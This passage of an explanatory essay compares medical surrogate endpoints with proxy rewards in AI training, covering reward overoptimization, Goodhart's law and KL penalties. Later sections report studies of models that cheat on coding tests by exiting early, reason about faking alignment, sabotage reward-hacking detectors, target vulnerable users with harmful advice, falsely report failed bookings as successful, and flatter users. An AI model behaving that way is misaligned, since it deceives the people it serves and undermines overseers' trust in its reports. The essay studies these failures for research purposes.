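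For some Black patients the bias is in the other direction. Wheeler and colleagues (2017) found that a variant of the G6PD gene, which is fairly common in people of African ancestry, lowered HbA1c by about 0.8 points in men who carried it. A doctor who subtracted 0.4 from every Black patient's HbA1c would make the error worse for these men.

*International Consensus on Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Danne, Nimri and colleagues, 2017) points out that HbA1c also misses swings in glucose. A patient who alternates between 60 and 250 mg/dL can have the same HbA1c as one who stays near 155, even if the laboratory measures HbA1c perfectly.

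The evidence that such differences led to harmful overtreatment is mixed. A high glycation index was associated with harm from strict treatment in ACCORD but with benefit in ADVANCE.

### How SPRINT measured blood pressure

SPRINT's strict target was a systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg, measured more carefully than in most clinics. The patient sat quietly for five minutes, then an automatic device took three readings a minute apart and averaged them. At many sites, the staff left the room. In an ordinary clinic, a nurse may take a single reading soon after the patient walks in, perhaps while talking, all of which tends to raise the reading.

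Drawz and colleagues (2020) compared SPRINT's blood pressure readings for 3,074 participants with those in the same patients' ordinary medical records. The routine readings averaged 7.3 mm Hg higher in the strict group and 4.6 higher in the standard group. The strict group's trial average of 121 would therefore have been about 128 in routine care. A doctor who brings a patient's routine reading down to 120 may be aiming for about 113 by SPRINT's method, lower than most of the strict group reached.

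Individual patients' routine readings ranged from about 30 mm Hg below their trial readings to 45 above, so subtracting 7 from every routine reading would not work either. A clinic that wants to use SPRINT's target needs to measure blood pressure in a way similar to the trial's.

Some critics argued that SPRINT's target applied only to readings taken with nobody else in the room. Johnson and colleagues (2018) surveyed the trial's sites and found that some always left patients alone and others never did. The strict target reduced cardiovascular events by a similar amount in both groups. The rest period and the averaging of several readings may therefore matter more than whether staff are present.

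### How much of the excess mortality error explains

Measurement error cannot explain the deaths on torcetrapib, because every treated patient took the same dose whatever their HDL reading. It was probably not the main cause of the deaths in ACCORD either, because laboratories usually measure HbA1c to within a few tenths of a percentage point and the two groups differed by 1.1 points. But HbA1c relates to glucose differently in different people, so doctors could still have overtreated some patients.

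The case is stronger in intensive care. Eerdekens and colleagues report that NICE-SUGAR's hospitals could use arterial, venous or fingerstick blood and any type of glucose meter. The first Leuven trial used arterial blood in a blood gas analyzer. Eerdekens and colleagues conclude that measurement and dosing methods may partly explain why the large trials found no benefit. One of them, Mesotten, also worked with the Leuven group on LOGIC-Insulin, so he had a professional interest in the importance of method.

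Meters that read too high also miss episodes of low glucose, so hypoglycemia could explain more of NICE-SUGAR's extra deaths than the recorded episodes suggest. In Bagshaw and colleagues' study, the adjusted odds of dying in the hospital among patients with sepsis were 1.3 times as high when glucose fell to about 63 to 70 mg/dL, and 3.8 times as high when it fell below 36. Much of that increase probably reflects how ill the patients were, so we can't use it to estimate how many deaths the missed episodes caused.

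The second Leuven trial is evidence against blaming the harm simply on inaccurate meters. It used a HemoCue device, whose 95% interval in Young's comparison was 19.8 mg/dL, about half that of a strip meter. Yet severe hypoglycemia was almost three times as common in its strict group as in NICE-SUGAR's. The Leuven patients were medical cases and may have been more prone to low glucose, but a fairly accurate meter did not prevent it.

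Comparing trials cannot isolate the effect of measurement because, as Mazeraud and colleagues point out, the trials also differed in feeding, insulin protocols and staff experience. TGC-Fast's low rate of hypoglycemia cannot be attributed to accurate analyzers alone, because its nurses also had dosing software.

To isolate the effect of measurement error, investigators would have to give every patient the same target and dosing rule and randomly assign the method of measuring glucose. Van Herpe and colleagues suggest that trials of sensor inaccuracy may not be desirable, presumably because investigators would deliberately give some patients worse readings. A hospital that already relies on fingersticks could avoid this by randomly assigning half of its patients to arterial testing, so that nobody would get less accurate readings than usual.

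## What happens to the real goal when an AI is pushed harder on a proxy?

In experiments with language models, pushing harder on a proxy reward typically improves performance on the real goal at first and then makes it worse. The decline may occur because reward models overrate particular kinds of bad answer, and training makes those answers more common. This is a more likely cause than random measurement error, which cannot explain the decline if it is normally distributed and unrelated to answer quality.

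Researchers can study the effect of pushing harder on a proxy in more detail in AI than in medicine, where most trials compare only two targets. They can test a language model at many points during training and plot how its performance on the real goal changes as it is optimized further for the proxy.

### A reward model in place of people

Plotting the curve takes a huge number of quality judgments, and paying people for them is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold model", which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), as the real goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues then optimized language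 models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

One of the questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy's top score was 0.90, for a muddled sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55.

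Single questions were erratic like this, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting model was roughly:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner.

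The best-of-n curve peaks at distance d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond it the answers are worse than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these results:

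| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 10 answers, and going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses only a little of that gain. Losing all of it would take a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers per question. Best-of-n is fairly safe in this example mainly because pushing it far takes so much computation.

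Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting model already produces, so its KL divergence from that model grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

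Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so gold scores peaked later and fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from being optimized against a proxy, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

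Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgments as the language model changes. If they split the same distance into k rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from 50 to 100. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less each time. It also reports a similar decline with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

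The gold model is itself a surrogate for human judgment. If people prefer answers that only look correct, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference, and this kind of experiment will not reveal the error. Answers could therefore become less helpful before the gold score starts to fall.

### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why performance on the real goal can rise and then fall as an AI is pushed harder on a proxy, even if nothing is random. They studied much simpler systems than language models. In one, a program moves around a grid of at most 14 by 14 squares and earns a reward that depends on where it goes.

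A program's behavior can be described by how often it takes each action in each place. These frequencies work as coordinates, so the possible behaviors form a solid with flat walls. A reward is a direction in this space, and behaviors further in that direction earn more of it. If the proxy and the real goal point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the real goal's reward. But when the program reaches a wall, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the wall, which may lower the real goal's reward.

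Suppose the real goal is an answer's accuracy, the proxy is accuracy plus polish, and the system's limits keep accuracy plus half of polish from exceeding 6. If the system starts at zero on both, it can raise the proxy fastest by improving them equally until each reaches 4. After that, it can gain two points of polish for every point of accuracy it gives up. As it makes that trade, the proxy rises from 8 to 12 while accuracy falls from 4 to 0.

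Karwowski and colleagues randomly generated thousands of goal-proxy pairs and optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. Performance on the real goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the pairs, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in language models. A fall was more likely when the angle between proxy and goal was wide and as the pressure increased.

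They also derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the first stretch raises the proxy by 1.41 per unit, so the cutoff is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. Along the wall the proxy gains only 0.45 per unit, so the rule stops training at the wall, where accuracy is highest.

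The stopping rule is a bit like Matthew Riddle's advice to back off when a diabetes patient's glucose is hardly responding, because both stop when extra effort barely moves the measure. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the real goal but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is cautious because it stops as soon as any goal within the allowed angle, θ, could get worse. If the true angle is wider than θ, the real goal can still fall.

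### Normally distributed error

Measurement error would be a simpler explanation for the fall. Suppose an answer's proxy score M is its real quality G plus an error E, where G and E are independent and normally distributed. G has mean μ and variance σ², and E has mean zero and variance τ². We want the average quality of answers that score m.

Let b = σ²/(σ² + τ²), and consider the quantity G − bM. Its covariance with M is σ² − b(σ² + τ²), which is zero. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. So G − bM has the same average, (1 − b)μ, whatever the score. Adding back bm gives:

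average quality at score m = μ + b(m − μ)

Since b is always positive, a higher score means better answers on average. Even if the error has nine times the variance of quality, a tenth of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. In the hospital ward example, the same formula gives 140 as the best estimate of the true glucose level when the reading is 160.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. If they are still jointly normal, with covariance c, then b becomes (σ² + c)/(σ² + τ² + 2c). This is still a constant, so the graph of quality against score is a straight line, and it slopes upward whenever quality varies more than the error does. Errors of this kind therefore cannot produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. In this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, proxy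 and quality become almost uncorrelated among the very highest scores, but average quality keeps improving.

### Heavy-tailed error

Errors can also have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. With a normal distribution, errors above six standard deviations are over a million times rarer than errors above three, but with a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, doubling the size might make errors only 5.7 times rarer.

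In a hypothetical example, half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are worthless, with a quality of 0. The error in each answer's score is at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds a larger value x is (0.1/x)^2.5. Someone keeps only the answers whose scores pass a threshold.

| Threshold | Good answers among those kept |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1.1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 11 | 56% |
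| 101 | 51% |

At a threshold of 1.1, every good answer passes and only one in 401 worthless answers does. At a threshold of 101, a good answer needs an error of 100 to pass and a worthless one needs an error of 101, which is nearly as likely, so passing depends almost entirely on luck. If the errors were normally distributed, the share of good answers among those that pass would keep rising towards 100% as the threshold rose.

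*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a similar result for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law error, average quality first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its level without selection. With exponential error, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, quality levels off. If quality has heavier tails than the error, strict selection works very well, because an extreme score then usually means an extremely good answer.

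A high correlation between proxy and goal offers less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed error and a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about the top 14%.

In the cases so far, the worst result has been losing the benefit of selection, but quality can fall below its starting average if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse answers. Selecting for higher and higher scores then lowers quality without limit. In a related example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. These are mathematical constructions and do not establish that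 real reward models make such errors.

### The errors of real reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random word fragments and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed higher-scoring ones.

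Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty can improve the real goal without limit if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score, their stand-in for the real goal, fall. Kwa's group thinks this happened because the error depends on quality, but acknowledges that Gao's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones it tested.

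When a proxy's error depends on quality, the dependence can be harmful even if scores are correct on average at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but it adds a normal error, with a standard deviation of, say, 2, to answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. Keeping only answers that score above 1 raises average quality to about 0.74. Keeping only those that score above 3 lowers it to about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with large positive errors.

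Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The two explanations are compatible, since both involve errors concentrated in certain kinds of answer. Pulse oximeters, similarly, are less accurate in some patients than in others. But Gao and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so the extremal explanation is the most plausible one but is not established.

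### What a KL penalty can fix

To keep a model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to the KL divergence from the starting model times a constant λ. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*.

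Under this formula, a weak penalty is risky because it magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model overrates a bad answer by 2 points. With λ = 1, this error multiplies the answer's odds relative to the others by e², or about 7. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between training on the proxy and training on the real goal grows as the reward model's errors increase and as λ shrinks.

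In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The model ended up with a lower KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized model at the same divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose most answers score about 0, but one in 32 million scores 1,000 by mistake. If training makes that answer appear once in a thousand times, the average proxy reward rises by 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.14. Nearly all the other answers stay the same, so users get no benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tails are heavy enough, the proxy reward can grow without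 limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

Capping the scores prevents this, but it can create a new error if the real goal also has extreme values. For example, capped rewards would penalize a trading program no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

Another remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches that of training on the real goal, and the gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of models. Using four models instead of one would therefore halve the gap. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, just as repeating a test cannot correct for a faulty glucose meter.

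Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared training methods on safety and summarization tasks. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum gain for its KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### How far the data allow developers to push

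Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment in 2026 with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters), proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons (M). The achievable gain in the real goal grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget K. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights answers, so the evidence for reinforcement learning is less direct.

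The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of a batch of random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best draw from a larger batch is only slightly better. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Raising the KL budget much beyond log M cannot bring further improvement, and it gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

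*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes from a purely theoretical model that a sufficiently capable system maximizing a proxy does catastrophically worse than present-day performance, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the real goal. The paper also proves that some proxy can still improve on present-day performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to harm the real goal, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI.

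Maier and colleagues are right that developers usually cannot calculate the turning point. Gao and colleagues could predict it only because they had a gold model, and developers have no such model of what people want. The evidence is weaker for Maier and colleagues' suggestion that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments the goal did not rise and then fall. Neither result is much evidence about far more capable systems, which might also game the measure deliberately.

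### Errors that do little harm

Some mistakes in a proxy reward hardly matter, and a few even help. In April 2026, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes do what in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. It has a single question and a fixed set of possible answers. In the simplest version, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

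(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

They identify two kinds of harmless error:

- The proxy gives an answer the wrong score, but the score is below the starting average. Training generally makes that answer rarer anyway, so the mistake matters only if the answer was the best one.
- The proxy gives the wrong score to an answer that the model almost never produces. The push is tiny because the probability is tiny, at least over a limited period of training.

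The second kind does not contradict the example in which a one-in-32-million answer ruined the average, because Shang and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1, so no single answer can have an enormous score.

The helpful error is scoring a mediocre answer too low. In one simulation, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and all others earn −1. If the model starts out giving the mediocre answer 20% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the average reward is −0.62, and the formula pushes the mediocre answer up about 18 times as hard as the best one. Training with correct rewards can therefore get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. When the proxy wrongly gives that answer −1, the model moves straight to the best one.

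Giving a bad answer the top score is a familiar proxy error. Through the same mechanism, giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm by delaying training if the model already produces that answer often.

Shang and colleagues then tested these ideas on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each with 13 different reward models and used another reward model to measure real improvement. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Ignoring some of the harmless mistakes generally made this measure a better predictor of how much the language model improved. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even the corrected measure was a poor guide for choosing a reward model. Surrogates in medicine can have the same problem, predicting patients' outcomes well but not how a treatment will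 change them.

In another experiment, a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once, where an instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work well. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but failed to do so without it.

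## Can AI training do harm beside its proxy, or harm some users while the average improves?

Experiments have shown both kinds of harm. Two training methods can bring a language model to the same score on a new task but damage its other abilities by very different amounts, much as two drugs can lower glucose equally but differ in how many patients die. A model can also learn to treat a small minority of users badly while its average rating rises. But some apparent side effects of training have a simpler explanation, which is that the proxy left out something people care about and training sacrificed it to raise the score.

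### Side effects and missing terms

In ACCORD and CHOIR, investigators could not cleanly separate harm done by the drugs from harm done by the level the drugs produced. AI researchers can make the equivalent distinction more cleanly, because they can train copies of one model in different ways and compare them at the same proxy score. If the damage depends on the method or the amount of training, it is a counterpart of drug toxicity. If every method that reaches the score does the same damage, the proxy is at fault, and developers have to add the missing term to the objective.

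Suppose a developer trains a tutoring chatbot to raise students' test scores. If relentless drilling raises scores but makes students miserable, any training method that finds this strategy will do the same harm, because the objective leaves out students' happiness. If one method also makes the chatbot lose its ability to use French, and another trains it to tutor equally well without that loss, the loss is a side effect of the first method.

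### Forgetting old skills

Forgetting is the closest match to drug toxicity. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the model's old skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning and declined much more with supervised fine-tuning. In math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses in old skills.

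The difference seems to come from how far each method moves the model. Many different answers can earn full marks, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on ones close to what the model already does, because it learns from the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever examples the trainer supplies, however unfamiliar. (Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but here it used less than supervised fine-tuning.)

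To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. They used KL divergence, averaged over the starting network's answers, to measure how far training had moved the network on the new task. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. They then calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distance moved mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which looks a lot like a dose effect.

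The relationship is weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning can also be slower. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but the model took longer to learn the new task.

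### Training a model to be warm

A similar-looking harm came mostly from the target itself, which was warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five language models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The models then gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, and the chance of an error rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one.

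To test whether fine-tuning had caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. They also told the two original models to be warm, without training them, and errors tended to rise as they had after warm training, though less consistently. Both results suggest that warmth itself makes these models less accurate. In medical terms, this is more like harm from reaching a dangerous level than harm from a toxic drug, so a gentler training method would probably not solve the problem.

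### A length penalty that worked

Fixing one fault in a proxy can make another worse. Reward models often overrate long answers, so developers sometimes subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They repeated each setting four times.

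| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and was wrong more often. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The same amount of training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. How much accuracy fell is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

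Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, while the reward model kept giving confident answers higher scores. They did not test this directly, and they used only one language model and one reward model.

Their mathematical model shows why such a correction can help one language model and harm another. Suppose the proxy gives equal weight to length, confidence and accuracy, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the KL penalty has strength λ. Removing the reward for length changes each of the other two by

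−ρ/λ

where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. If λ is 1 and longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5) but more accurate (ρ = 0.5), confidence rises by half a standard deviation and accuracy falls by half. If another model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, the same correction makes that model more accurate. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives identical results in both cases, so developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and look at the answers that come out.

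Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like this one. None reported enough to show that the correction had removed the bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. The trivia result is better described as a term missing from the objective than as toxicity of the training method, because the harm appeared when the objective changed while the method and number of training steps stayed the same. Giving factual accuracy more weight in the reward would address it directly.

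### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a wider kind of damage. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through documents describing them or through instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail it.

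The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing those tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in casual chats but not in more complex tasks, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also notes.

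MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%.

This result comes close to a direct test for toxicity. The model cheated about as much however the researchers framed the task, and so presumably scored about as well, but the other harm depended on the framing. The cheating was a missing-term problem, because the tests did not distinguish an honest solution from a trick. The sabotage was a side effect, because it did nothing to raise the coding score. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, while a model with permission to cheat does not.

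The remedies may leave some of this harm hidden. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, and the problem seemed to disappear. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a version trained on only 20% insecure code gave bad answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like code.

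Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Repeating the permission used in training could later trigger bad behavior, and so could harmless instructions with similar wording. The effect was smaller when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its models. In separate work, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes made inoculation prompting less effective. These experiments mostly used small, artificial datasets, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in commercial models.

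### Side effects that help

Some side effects of training are good, like those of the diabetes drug empagliflozin. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests of safety and usefulness, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. The difference was statistically significant on 33 tests, with the new model better on 30 and worse on 3.

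In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. Jagadeesh and colleagues work at OpenAI, and many of the tests were the company's own, but the results are hard to explain unless training in one area changes behavior in others.

The idea of toxicity therefore applies well to AI. Forgetting and the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment both depended on the means of training, and researchers showed this more directly than anyone did in ACCORD. The idea of a dose applies less well, because KL divergence predicts forgetting only roughly, and the inoculation result depended on what training taught the model rather than on the amount of training. If training damages a model, developers can also discard it and return to a saved copy, an option doctors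 don't have with patients.

### One score for people who disagree

A reward model usually gives an answer the same score no matter who asked the question. If people disagree about which answer is better, the score combines their choices, and training can then push the model towards giving every user the answer the majority prefers.

Suppose people ask about a common medicine, and the model can give a short answer or one with a long warning. For 80% of users the short answer is better by 1 point, because they don't need the warning. For the other 20%, who have a condition that makes the medicine risky, the answer with the warning is better by 2 points.

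Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a person prefers one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better the first answer is for that person. The majority then picks the short answer 73% of the time, and the minority picks it 12%. Overall, the short answer wins 61% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by log(0.61/0.39), or about 0.44. The second row of this table shows what happens if the warning is worth 5 points to the minority.

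| Value of the warning to the minority | Short answer wins | Its lead in the reward model | Average change if everyone gets it, compared with half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% | 0.44 | +0.2 |
| 5 points | 59% | 0.35 | −0.1 |

In the first row the average user gains, but each member of the minority loses a full point. In the second row the average user loses, but the reward model still scores the short answer higher. A person who cares five times as much can pick the other answer only once per comparison, so large stakes for a few people barely change the score.

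More optimization pressure makes this worse. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, a lead of 0.44 is enough for training to raise the model's rate of short answers from 50% to about 99%, so the minority almost never gets the warning.

### Users who reward bad advice

A model can also learn to treat users differently, which may be more dangerous than giving everyone the same answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users approved of encouragement, and the rest approved of sensible advice.

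When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. In the main experiment, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

After this training, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Reading conversations at random would not reliably reveal the problem either. With 2% of users affected, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none from those users (0.98¹⁰⁰).

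Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking.

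The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how common it is. That depends on how many real people give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them, and even a very small share of a popular chatbot's users would be a lot of people.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

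Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. This was in effect a randomized trial, but its outcomes were ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version, and the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

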